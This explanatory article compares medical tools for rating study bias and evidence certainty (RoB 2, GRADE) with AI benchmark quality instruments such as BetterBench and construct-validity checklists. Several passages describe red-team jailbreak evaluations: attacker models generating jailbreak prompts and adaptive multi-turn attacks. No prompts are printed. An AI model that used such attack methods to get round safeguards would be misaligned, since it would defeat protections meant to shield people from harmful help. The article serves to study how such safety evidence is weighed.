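# Quality Ratings for AI Benchmarks and Evaluations as Early Risk-of-Bias Tools for Safety Evidence

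## How medicine rates studies, and what AI evaluations are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks contain exam questions with an answer key, and others contain dangerous requests that a model should refuse. An evaluation is any test of an AI system meant to support a claim about it, such as running a benchmark. When the claim is that the system's risk is acceptable, the results are safety evidence.

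Because benchmarks can be badly made and evaluations badly run, several research groups have published instruments for rating them since 2024, including a scorecard, checklists and a first risk-of-bias tool for studies of medical chatbots. Medicine has used such instruments for much longer, because anyone who wants to know whether a treatment works has to decide which trials to believe. Medical reviewers split that decision into two questions. They first ask whether flaws in each study's design or conduct may have pushed its result away from the truth. They then ask how much confidence the studies deserve together. Much of the difficulty in rating AI evaluations comes from confusing these questions with each other and with different ones, such as whether a paper reports everything that was done.

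### From test item to safety claim

Producing a safety score takes a few steps. Someone writes or collects the test items, and the model answers them. A grader, which may be a person, an answer key or another AI model, marks each answer. A scoring rule combines the marks into a number, which the developer uses to make a statement about the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, contains an example. One of its evaluations tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The items are a fixed set of jailbreaks about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, which OpenAI had other AI models generate. Astra answers without the additional safeguards that surround the public product, and the score is the share of attacks in which it refuses to give unsafe help.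 OpenAI claims that Astra is its "most robust frontier model to date", both on this test and on another in which the attacker adapts over several turns. In a separate post, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Errors can enter at every step, starting with the test items. OpenAI had instructed the attacking models to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the company notes that lower refusal rates were to be expected for those models. To check that Astra had not merely learned one attacker's habits, OpenAI drew half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate Astra's training data. Errors can also occur when the test is run. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the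 earlier runs.

The grader is usually software, since nobody can read thousands of answers for every new model. OpenAI describes an "autograder" for its tests of disallowed content, which scores the outputs and checks, among other things, that the model produced nothing unsafe. A score's meaning depends on the grader and the policy behind it. Both change over time, and OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards.

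The last step, drawing a claim from a score, is the easiest to overlook. Another test in the Astra card uses conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, which OpenAI chose because its existing models were handling them poorly. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result supports a comparison of the two models on hard cases, but not an estimate of how often Astra will respond unsafely to the public. OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

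### One result of one study: RoB 2

The international organisation Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of health research, which gather all the studies that bear on a question and weigh them together. For randomised trials, where chance decides which patients receive the treatment and which the alternative, it recommends a tool called RoB 2. According to *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), reviewers apply the tool to a single result, meaning an estimate of a treatment's effect on one outcome against one alternative. If a review uses a trial's results for both pain and deaths, the trial needs two assessments.

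RoB 2 has five domains. Reviewers must go through all of them and may not add others.

| Domain | How bias can get in | What the reviewer asks, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | Staff who can foresee the next assignment steer certain patients into one group | Did the trial conceal the sequence of assignments? |
| Deviations from the intended interventions | Patients disappointed to be in the comparison group seek the treatment elsewhere | Did participants know which treatment they were getting? |
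| Missing outcome data | The most depressed patients do not return for follow-up | Is an outcome more likely to be missing when it is bad? |
| Measurement of the outcome | An assessor who knows who had the treatment expects improvement and sees it | Did the assessors know who had received what? |
| Selection of the reported result | The authors measure pain on several scales and publish the most favourable | Did the authors settle their analysis plan before they saw the outcome data? |

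In the tool, these prompts are called signalling questions. Reviewers can answer yes, probably yes, no, probably no or no information. "Probably yes" counts the same as "yes"; the difference only records whether the reviewer had firm evidence or made a judgement. "No information" is for cases where the report doesn't give the relevant details and a guess would be unreasonable. For example, if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial for a regulator but didn't report how it concealed the assignments, a reviewer may still answer "probably yes". An algorithm then converts the answers in each domain into a rating of low risk of bias, some concerns or high risk of bias. Reviewers can overrule the algorithm but have to write down why, and they should count only problems large enough to affect the conclusions.

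The overall judgement is based on the five domain judgements, without a points total. A result is at low risk only if all five domains are. One domain with some concerns is enough to bring the whole result to "some concerns", and one domain at high risk makes the whole result high risk, so flawless randomisation does not make up for a badly measured outcome. Several domains with some concerns can also make the result high risk if together they substantially lower confidence in it.

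Higgins and colleagues use missing data to show why a domain cannot be reduced to a simple cut-off. Suppose 1,000 people receive a treatment and the trial records outcomes for only 900, of whom 18 died. The death rate appears to be 2%. If 20 of the missing 100 also died, the true rate is 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%, nearly twice as high, even though only a tenth of the data were missing. The bias depends on whether the people who dropped out differ from those who stayed, and the trial report may give only hints about that.

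The measurement domain shows why ratings apply to individual results rather than whole trials. Suppose a trial's assessors were not blinded, meaning they knew who received which treatment. This hardly matters for deaths, which need no interpretation. Reading an X-ray does require interpretation, so that result is rated at least "some concerns", and high risk if the assessor's knowledge probably influenced the reading. For pain, the patient is the assessor, even when a blinded interviewer fills in the form. The same trial can therefore give a trustworthy result about deaths and a doubtful one about pain.

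### All the evidence on one outcome: GRADE

A doctor or a guideline panel rarely acts on one trial. Reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the whole body of evidence on an outcome. An informal group of researchers began work on it in 2000, and according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations endorse or use it. The group defines certainty with decisions in mind, as how sure reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a particular threshold or within a particular range.

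*Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), describes four levels of certainty. "High" means the assessors are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. "Moderate" means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. "Low" means it may well be substantially different, and "very low" means it is likely to be.

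*Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A body of randomised trials starts at high certainty. A body of non-randomised studies, such as those that follow people who chose a treatment and people who did not, starts at low, because the two groups may have differed from the outset. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a risk-of-bias tool for non-randomised studies, may start at high instead, but they then normally rate down two levels for the lack of randomisation, which also brings the rating to low. Reviewers then consider five reasons for rating down. They lower the rating by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one.

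- Risk of bias: the studies behind the estimate have flaws of the kind that RoB 2 covers.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree, and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the studies differ from the decision in their patients, treatment, comparison or outcome. Trials in people with diabetes are indirect evidence about heart patients in general.
- Imprecision: few participants or few events leave a wide range of plausible effects.
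- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared. Schünemann and colleagues cite 14 trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, which together enrolled only 1,432 patients, found large benefits and had heavy involvement from sponsors.

Reviewers use the ratings of single studies to judge the first of these reasons. In *Core GRADE 4*, part of a series that reduces GRADE to its essentials, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) have reviewers sort the studies into low and high risk of bias, then compare the two groups' results to see whether the risk of bias made a difference. If high-risk studies dominate, reviewers usually lower the certainty rating. If the low-risk studies provide substantial evidence that differs importantly from the rest, reviewers keep only the low-risk studies. If the two groups agree, they use all the studies and do not rate down.

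Three things can raise a grade, mostly for non-randomised evidence. The first is a large effect. Observational studies of bicycle helmets found that the odds of head injury among wearers were about 0.31 times those of other cyclists, which Schünemann and colleagues consider enough to raise the grade from low to moderate when no obvious bias explains it. The second is a dose-response gradient. The painkiller rofecoxib was associated with 1.33 times the risk of cardiovascular events at lower doses and 2.19 times at higher ones. The third is that the plausible biases all work against the finding. Studies covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals than in not-for-profit ones, even though the not-for-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients.

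For example, Schünemann and colleagues reach three different grades within one review of compression stockings on long flights. The review's nine trials compared travellers with and without stockings, and the evidence for every outcome starts with a grade of high.

For symptomless deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein that the traveller does not notice, nine trials with 2,637 people gave a risk ratio of 0.10. This means wearers had a tenth of the risk of non-wearers, so 10 cases per 1,000 travellers would fall to 1. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was 0.04 to 0.26. The reviewers found no reason to lower the certainty rating, so it stayed high.

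For clots in the superficial veins, the risk ratio was 0.45, from eight trials with 1,804 people, and the interval ran from 0.18 to 1.13. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the data are consistent with either a large benefit or a small harm. This imprecision lowered the grade one level, to moderate.

The most striking result was for leg swelling. Across six trials and 1,246 people, stocking wearers scored an average of 4.7 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, with a narrow interval of 4.5 to 4.9. The reviewers still gave this evidence a low grade, because nobody had validated the scale, which they classed as indirectness, and because the people measuring the swelling knew who had worn stockings, which is a risk of bias. Measuring more travellers the same way would have made the estimate more precise without fixing either problem.

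The review gives no estimate of the effect on clots with symptoms, clots in the lung or deaths, because none occurred among its 2,821 participants. The high grade for symptomless clots does not apply to these outcomes, which a traveller would care about most.

### Five notions of quality

The "quality" of a study or test can mean at least five things. Reporting quality is how completely a study's report describes what was done, whether or not it was done well. Good practice is how far the people who built or ran a test followed the steps their field recommends, such as releasing the code or justifying the sample size. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what it is said to measure. Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in a study's design or conduct push its result systematically away from the truth. Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be in a finding, given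 all the relevant studies.

Medicine took time to separate study quality from risk of bias. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias*, a survey of the advice Cochrane groups gave to reviewers, found that some groups recommended quality items that had nothing to do with bias. For example, calculating the sample size in advance is good practice, but omitting the calculation does not bias the result.

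The stockings review shows other ways these notions differ. It lowered the certainty of the result for superficial clots by one level for imprecision alone, without raising any concern about bias. The swelling result had a problem of construct validity, because the scale may not have measured swelling, and a separate problem of bias, because the raters may have seen what they expected. Blinding the raters would have solved only the bias problem.

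Reporting quality and risk of bias are perhaps the easiest pair to confuse, because a reviewer has to judge the bias from the report. Suppose the report of one of the swelling trials described its methods in full, including who measured the legs, when, on which scale, and that the raters could see the stockings. The reporting would be excellent, but the result would still be at risk of bias. A trial can also be well run but poorly reported, like the regulatory trial whose investigators forgot to describe how they concealed the assignments.

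OpenAI's jailbreak test is a similar case. OpenAI disclosed that the attacking models had been aiming at earlier GPT models, which is good reporting but does not make the comparison fair. Prompts selected because they worked against an older model will tend to make a newer one look safer, even if the two are equally easy to jailbreak by other means. This test would get full marks on a checklist item about whether the developer described the prompts' origin, but a reviewer using a risk-of-bias tool would have to judge how that origin affects the gap between the two scores. It is hard to tell from outside how large the effect is here. Medicine has the same difficulty after decades of practice. Guyatt and colleagues concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias, and they doubt that anyone will find out.

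## Good practice: the BetterBench scorecard

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., NeurIPS 2024) presents a scorecard for AI benchmarks. It defines a high-quality benchmark as one that is interpretable, clear about its purpose and scope, and usable. A benchmark could meet this definition and still give misleading results, so the scorecard measures only good practice. Unlike RoB 2, which rates individual results, BetterBench gives each benchmark a single set of scores, regardless of which model someone later runs on it or how carefully they do so.

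### How the authors chose the criteria

BetterBench, whose authors are mostly at Stanford University, started from the literature on benchmarking in AI and in fields such as transistor hardware, environmental quality and bioinformatics. Researchers in those fields recommend, for example, that test data resemble real data and that anyone be able to obtain the scripts. The authors also interviewed more than 20 policymakers, model developers, benchmark developers, model users and AI researchers. The interviews had no set format, but in each one the authors showed the interviewee their criteria and asked for comments.

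They used this work to derive a five-stage life cycle. Developers design a benchmark by deciding what to test and how, then implement it by collecting the data and writing the code. They document it, maintain it after release and eventually retire it, for instance because models have reached the maximum score.

BetterBench scores only the criteria that a benchmark's developers control and that the paper's authors and interviewees agreed on. It offers advice instead where the right choice depends on context or would be hard for an outsider to check. Problems that developers cannot solve alone, or that need more research, are listed as open challenges, including construct validity. This makes the scorecard practical to use, but it favours features that anyone can see, such as a licence, over those that take an expert to judge.

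### How the scoring works

A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning the issue without dealing with it and 0 for not mentioning it. One criterion, for example, is whether the developers documented the benchmark's limitations. The benchmark gets 5 points if they only remark briefly on the limits of AI evaluation in general, 10 if they discuss the limits of either its design or its use, and 15 if they discuss both. Reviewers leave out criteria that do not apply.

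Three authors first scored the same benchmark separately, to find criteria they had understood differently. At least two authors then reviewed each benchmark independently and agreed on a final score. They could call in a third reviewer to settle disputes but never needed to. They used only material from the benchmark's own developers, such as the paper, website and code, so an outside audit that found wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key would not have changed its score.

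Each stage's score is the plain average of its criteria. BetterBench reports the design score separately and combines the other three stages into a usability score, which is the plain average of all their applicable criteria. When every criterion applies, 18 of the 32 criteria in the usability score concern documentation and only three concern maintenance.

Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 or more a sign of a "reasonably good benchmark", because such a benchmark at least partly meets the criteria on average. It may still miss several of them entirely. For example, design has 14 criteria, so an average of 10 takes 140 points, which a benchmark can reach with the full 15 points on nine criteria, 5 on a tenth and none on the other four.

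### Which version the numbers come from

Reuel and colleagues' November 2024 preprint and the PDF in the conference proceedings both describe 46 criteria and 24 benchmarks, but the abstract on the proceedings website gives 40 practices and 25 benchmarks.

The abstract's figures of 40 criteria and 25 benchmarks probably come from an earlier draft. The paper's checklist for benchmark developers still has 40 items: 14 for design, 11 for implementation, 12 for documentation and three for maintenance. The full scoring guide has six more criteria, all about documenting data: permanent identifiers, standardised metadata, preprocessing, annotation, representativeness and the use of a standard documentation format. A developer who relied on the printed checklist would miss these six, which reviewers score. The number 25 also appears in a flow diagram, although the paper lists 24 benchmarks by name.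 The later figures are therefore most likely 46 criteria and 24 benchmarks.

*What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief based on the paper, contains a smaller discrepancy. Its criteria counts for the stages add up to 47. It seems to count one criterion twice, since the paper puts the reporting of statistical significance under implementation in one list and under documentation in another.

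BetterBench also has a public database of its assessments. In September 2026 its website still described 46 criteria and 24 benchmarks, the same totals as in 2024. The database shows each benchmark's rating of one to three stars and its design and usability scores, and users can open an explanation of the score on every criterion. Developers can submit new benchmarks, and anyone who disagrees with an assessment can request another.

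### What the authors found

Sixteen of the 24 benchmarks test foundation models, large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The other eight test more specialised systems, such as programs that play video games or classify medical images. BetterBench prioritised benchmarks in common use. The averages differ slightly between the two versions of the paper.

| Stage | Criteria | Average score in the preprint | Average score in the proceedings |
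|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Implementation | 11 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Documentation | 18 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

Implementation was the weakest stage in both versions. Foundation-model benchmarks averaged 5.5 at this stage, compared with about 7.5 for the others. Across all 24 benchmarks, the average usability score was 8.7, below BetterBench's threshold of 10.

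Much of the weakness is in reproducibility. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy script for replicating their original results, and another four had scripts for only some of them. Only three displayed a build status, an automatic notice that the latest version of the code runs.

Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks came with neither repeated runs of the same model nor any estimate of uncertainty. A model's score can change between runs. If it varies by three points, a two-point lead over another model may be noise, and a user who sees only one score for each model cannot tell whether it is.

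The paper's best-known comparison is between two question-answering benchmarks. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, had the lowest weighted average of all 24 benchmarks, at 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Both versions of the paper give these figures. The policy brief gives 5.0 and 10.9 for usability alone, so the paper's figures presumably also include design.

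Reuel and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini reported results on both benchmarks without mentioning the difference in quality. They worry that this could mislead readers about how well the models perform. BetterBench's scores are weak evidence for that worry. MMLU came last in design, documentation and maintenance, so its developers did and explained less than the developers of the other benchmarks. But a higher MMLU score may still reflect greater knowledge, and BetterBench did not test whether it does.

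A benchmark can also do well at one stage and badly at another. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, came first in documentation and third from last in maintenance. Version 0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, had the highest design score. BOLD, which measures social bias in generated text, had the lowest implementation score.

Benchmarks with higher design scores tended to have higher usability scores, with a correlation of 0.69 in the preprint and 0.66 in the proceedings. The authors infer that poorly designed benchmarks tend to be less usable. Another possible explanation is that many design criteria reward written descriptions, so a team that writes thorough papers will do well on both scores.

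BetterBench found no statistically significant difference between foundation-model benchmarks and the others in average design or usability. The project's website goes further than the paper, reporting "statistically significant quality differences within and across both categories".

### What the criteria measure

The overall score reflects good practice, but the individual criteria cover several kinds of quality. The table groups ten of these criteria by what a benchmark needs for full marks.

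| Criterion | What earns 15 points | Notion of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Code comments | Comments explain all the relevant code | Good practice (usability) |
| Contact person | Users can easily find contact details | Good practice (usability) |
| Domain experts | An author has a background in the field, or the developers explain how outside experts shaped the design | Good practice that supports construct validity |
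| Limitations | The developers discuss the limits of both the design and its use | Reporting quality |
| Data annotation | The developers describe the annotators, their guidelines, the quality checks and how far annotators agreed | Reporting quality |
| Link between concept and task | The developers describe how every task reflects the ability they want to test | Reporting on construct validity |
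| Automatic grading | The developers describe how they validated the grader and what they found | Reporting on risk of bias |
| Different wordings | The benchmark asks the same thing in several ways, and the developers explain how they varied the wording | Construct validity |
| Check for training on the test | The benchmark includes a task that can reveal whether a model trained on its data | Risk of bias |
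| Statistical uncertainty | The developers test significance for at least one model and give error bounds | Imprecision, which affects certainty of evidence |

The criterion on the link between concept and task comes closest to requiring a validity argument. If a developer claims that a multiple-choice quiz about statutes measures the ability to give legal advice, a full description of the supposed link earns 15 points even if no lawyer would find it convincing. Similarly, a developer who validates an automatic grader and reports that it makes many mistakes fully meets the grading criterion.

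The contamination criteria address bias more directly, because a model trained on the test items may score higher than its ability warrants. One criterion gives full marks for encrypting the items or marking every relevant file with a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets model developers find the files and remove them from their training data. BetterBench acknowledges that nobody can force developers to remove the files. Full marks therefore mean that a benchmark has a safeguard, but they don't guarantee that a particular model's score is free of contamination.

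Some maintenance criteria are rough proxies. A benchmark gets full marks for its feedback channel if its code repository has no open issues. BetterBench notes that this may mean that the benchmark works well or that hardly anyone uses it.

### How averages hide a missing argument

Because all criteria have equal weight, strengths in minor matters can make up for a serious gap. Suppose two benchmarks score 10 on 43 of the 46 criteria and differ only on the other three. Benchmark A's developers fully explain how its tasks reflect the ability they want to test, but they wrote no code comments and give their names without contact details. Benchmark B's developers don't explain this at all, but their code comments and contact details are excellent.

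| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Link between concept and task | 15 | 0 |
| Code comments | 0 | 15 |
| Contact person | 5 | 15 |
| The other 43 criteria | 430 | 430 |
| Total | 450 | 460 |
| Average over 46 criteria | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Benchmark B reaches 10, while A falls just short. Someone who needs to know what a score means would probably still prefer A, whose missing comments and contact details are easy to add.

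The separate design score gives some protection because it excludes code comments and contact details. On design alone, A scores 10.4 and B scores 9.3. But B's developers could raise that score to 10 without explaining the link. They would only have to raise two other design criteria from 10 points to 15, for example by fully reporting how well humans and random guessing do on the test. RoB 2 has no points total, so it does not allow this kind of trade.

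Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria differ in importance and in the effort they take, and that developers could "game" the assessment by concentrating on the easy ones. They reply that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none. In the policy brief, they add that small changes such as documenting the code and naming a contact take little time and can make a benchmark much more usable.

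This is a good reason to give developers a checklist, since every item they complete is likely to help someone, but it is a weaker reason to compare benchmarks by their averages. Benchmark A also meets most of the criteria, and it ranks below B only because its developers put their effort into a different criterion.

The distinction matters most if a regulator relies on the scores. BetterBench suggests that regulators could accept only benchmarks above a certain score as proof that a model complies with the rules. It also warns that its assessment provides only a minimum assurance of quality and is not enough to judge whether a benchmark suits a particular use. A regulator that set the pass mark at an overall average of 10 would accept Benchmark B and reject Benchmark A.

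Developers may also be generous when they assess their own work. BetterBench filled in the 40-item checklist for itself, answering "yes" to 28 items, "not applicable" to 12 and "no" to none. Some of the "yes" answers referred to files planned for release on publication, and one had no justification. BetterBench used a stronger safeguard, two independent reviewers, when scoring other people's benchmarks.

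### What the scorecard leaves out

BetterBench states that judging construct validity is beyond the scope of its assessment. It says that experts in the relevant field would probably have to analyse a benchmark in depth to decide whether it captures a concept. This was not feasible for 24 benchmarks on subjects as different as commonsense reasoning, financial trading and self-driving cars. The scorecard can therefore show whether developers defined what they meant to test, but not whether they succeeded in testing it.

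BetterBench also has no score for how well a benchmark resists gaming, which is when developers raise a model's score without improving the ability being tested. It discusses this resistance among the design choices that depend on context or are hard to verify. It scores a few related precautions, such as the contamination checks and whether the benchmark's developers set rules for people who publish results. A benchmark gets full marks for having such rules even if nobody can enforce them.

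Retirement is the only stage of the life cycle without scored criteria. BetterBench recommends that developers announce their plans, archive the data and code, and clearly mark the benchmark as retired. It does not score these steps because most of the 24 benchmarks were still in active use and there was no way to predict what their developers would do later. BetterBench also notes that models have reached the top of some benchmarks within months of release. Such a benchmark can no longer separate the best models, but it would lose no points for this. Reuel has since co-led a study of this problem, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026).

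BetterBench is designed for public benchmarks and leaves private ones to future work. Many of the tests that AI companies use as safety evidence are private, including the jailbreak prompts that OpenAI generated to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Several of the implementation criteria assume that outsiders can get the code and at least some access to the test items. A developer may have good reasons to withhold both when the prompts are dangerous.

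## Construct validity: two reviews and their checklists

Two later reviews examined construct validity, which BetterBench had left to experts in each field. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied 445 benchmarks for large language models in *Measuring what Matters*. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) studied 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, posted in January 2026 and since revised. Each team also wrote a checklist for developers. A completed checklist mostly shows that developers have made a case for their benchmark, and other evidence is needed to tell whether that case is right.

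### From phenomenon to claim

Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a chain. Developers start with a phenomenon, the ability or tendency they want to measure. They choose a task for the model and a metric that turns its answers into a score, then use the score to support a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. A developer might then claim that a model with a high score is good at mathematical reasoning.

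Any step in this chain can fail. If "reasoning" has no clear meaning, nobody can tell which problems belong in the test. A model that solves a problem but writes the answer in the wrong format loses the mark because of the metric. A developer who draws conclusions about reasoning in general from a test of school arithmetic makes a claim the task can't support, however carefully it was built.

Safety benchmarks tend to have longer chains. Someone who wants to know whether a model helps criminals has to imagine how criminals would use it, write prompts to match, decide which outputs count as harmful and reduce those outputs to a number. Yu and colleagues call the result a "proxy-of-a-proxy". In their example, a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23. Users' exposure to harm has not necessarily halved, because researchers have usually not established how such a scale relates to harm.

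### Kinds of validity

Psychologists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as personality, and they distinguish several kinds of validity. A benchmark's developers could check each kind.

Content validity is how fully a benchmark's tasks cover the phenomenon it is meant to measure. AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, is based on a list of risks drawn from government regulations and company policies. Of three earlier safety benchmarks compared with this list, the broadest covered 71% of the detailed risk categories. Its gaps included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups, so even a perfect score would be no evidence about those risks.

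Ecological validity is how closely the task resembles real use. WebShop, a benchmark for shopping assistants, has partial ecological validity because its developers collected the tasks from real people but have the model carry them out on a mock website. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is further from real use. One of its prompts describes a doctor with two patients, one slim and one obese, and asks which has had healthy habits. Yu and colleagues note that real medical questions involve specialist facts and a much richer clinical setting. In GRADE's terms, this mismatch would be a form of indirectness.

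Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance elsewhere. Students take the American mathematics competition AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. According to Bean and colleagues, AIME scores would therefore not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers. In medicine, researchers could check predictive validity by comparing models' scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with how well the same models support doctors in practice.

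Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other measures of the same thing. Discriminant validity means that it agrees less well with measures of something else. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates both with mathematics benchmarks. Models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should also do well on another, and the two sets of scores should agree more closely with each other than with scores on, say, a vocabulary test. Poor discriminant validity is a particular worry for safety. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that some safety scores mainly reflect general capability, in which case a more capable model would look safer without behaving more safely.

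### What Bean and colleagues found

The review started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then screened the titles and abstracts, removing papers that did not present a new benchmark, that needed audio or video, or that were mainly about something else. This left 522 papers, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of them. The automated screening probably removed some eligible papers, since in a trial on 50 papers it wrongly excluded one of the nine that human readers kept.

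Of the papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. By these figures, about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition.

Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language question into a database query. More than a quarter (28.5%) used only constructed tasks, such as reading an invented conversation and saying what each speaker believes. About 39% took at least some of their items from whatever datasets were readily available, which makes it hard to argue that the items cover the phenomenon. The paper's figures for reused material are inconsistent. Its results section gives 42.6% for benchmarks that reuse earlier benchmarks alone, but its recommendations give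 38.2% for earlier benchmarks and human exams combined.

For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with an answer key. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented some evidence for their benchmark's construct validity. About a third compared their results with those of similar benchmarks (35.2%), and about as many with human performance (32.4%). Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, but in the detailed coding only 23 papers, about 5%, did so. Most of the 31.2% seems to come from another 119 papers that the reviewers coded as realistic in themselves.

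The reviewers gave much more favourable answers when asked whether a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition, with 435 yes and 18 no. Benchmark developers apparently seldom claim more than their definitions allow, but this is only mildly reassuring because a vague definition allows broad claims.

These percentages are approximate. One reviewer did the primary coding for most papers. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52 and lower values for several of the main questions.

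The sample also leaves out benchmarks published in specialised venues and those that companies release without peer review. Industry researchers took part in about half of the papers, so the missing industry work is what companies choose not to submit. OpenAI's private jailbreak prompts, for example, could not have entered the review. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concern alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values, so the results mostly describe tests of what models can do.

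### Eight recommendations, applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned these weaknesses into eight recommendations, each with three or four checklist items. They tried them out on GSM8K.

| Recommendation | What developers should do | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise definition, state its scope and measure any components separately | It names both the ability and the task, but does not separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
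| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for unrelated skills and for format requirements, and validate any software that extracts answers | Its developers gave their own model a calculator, but did not build one into the benchmark |
| Construct a representative dataset | Sample across the whole range of possible tasks, check the items and include variations known to trip up models | The question writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the data, but there are no reworded questions |
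| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say what comes from earlier datasets, and compare results on the old and new versions | This does not arise, because the developers wrote the questions from scratch |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for it, keep some items back and check whether models may have seen the source material | It has no canary string or held-back questions, and models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind |
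| Use statistics to compare models | Justify the sample size and report uncertainty | It has a large sample, and the developers report several runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Find out whether models fail for lack of the intended ability or for some other reason | The developers did not do this, although other researchers later did |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why the tasks and metric suit the definition, compare the benchmark with similar ones and discuss its limits | The developers explain how it differs from other mathematics datasets, but not how mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

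Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is "generally valid" for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they are more cautious about interpreting its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. A single validity rating for GSM8K would therefore mislead people who use the scores to support a different claim from the one the rater had in mind.

The checklist has no points or pass mark. The paper suggests that developers publish their answers as an appendix and explain every item they skipped. Readers can then see when an argument is missing, whereas in BetterBench's average, a high score for code comments can mask a missing argument.

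A checklist completed at GSM8K's release could not have revealed its most serious weakness, contamination. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably helped to raise GSM8K scores over the years. Other researchers provided the evidence by writing new questions and finding that models did worse on them. At release, the developers could have met the checklist's contamination items by adding a canary string and keeping some questions back, and contamination might still have raised scores.

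### Gaps in safety benchmarks

Yu and colleagues define AI safety as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so their review covers bias, privacy and toxic language as well as jailbreaks. They searched conference papers and preprints, then coded benchmarks in batches until they found no new patterns, which happened after about 160 benchmarks. They continued to 210 as a check.

This method is better suited to finding the range of problems than to measuring how common each one is. A team can stop seeing new kinds of flaw long before it has a representative sample. The broad definition also let in some odd cases, such as a paper about children's rights in the age of big data and a study of vulnerable software packages. Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicating trends.

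Most benchmarks test for problems their developers already expect. Of the 210, 170 (81%) test only predefined, well-understood risks, for instance with a fixed list of known jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new forms of an expected problem, for example by automatically altering jailbreak prompts until one works. Five cover problems that researchers know from other fields but rarely treat as safety matters, such as how a self-driving system handles road scenes unlike its training data. Only two were designed to find behaviour that nobody had anticipated, and in one of these, language models wrote the test questions.

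Most of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which count an insult and a set of instructions for building a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the distinctions in 14 of those.

In addition, 68% test only single turns, meaning one prompt and one answer, so they cannot detect manipulation that builds up over a long conversation or an attacker who learns from each refusal. OpenAI's second jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, in which the attacker adapts over several turns, addresses that gap.

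Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed acknowledge uncertainty, whereas Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. This gap does not necessarily mean that safety researchers are more careful about uncertainty, because the two teams coded different things. A sentence warning that results may vary was enough to count as acknowledging uncertainty, and most of the safety papers did little more than that.

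### The 37-item checklist and AIR 2024

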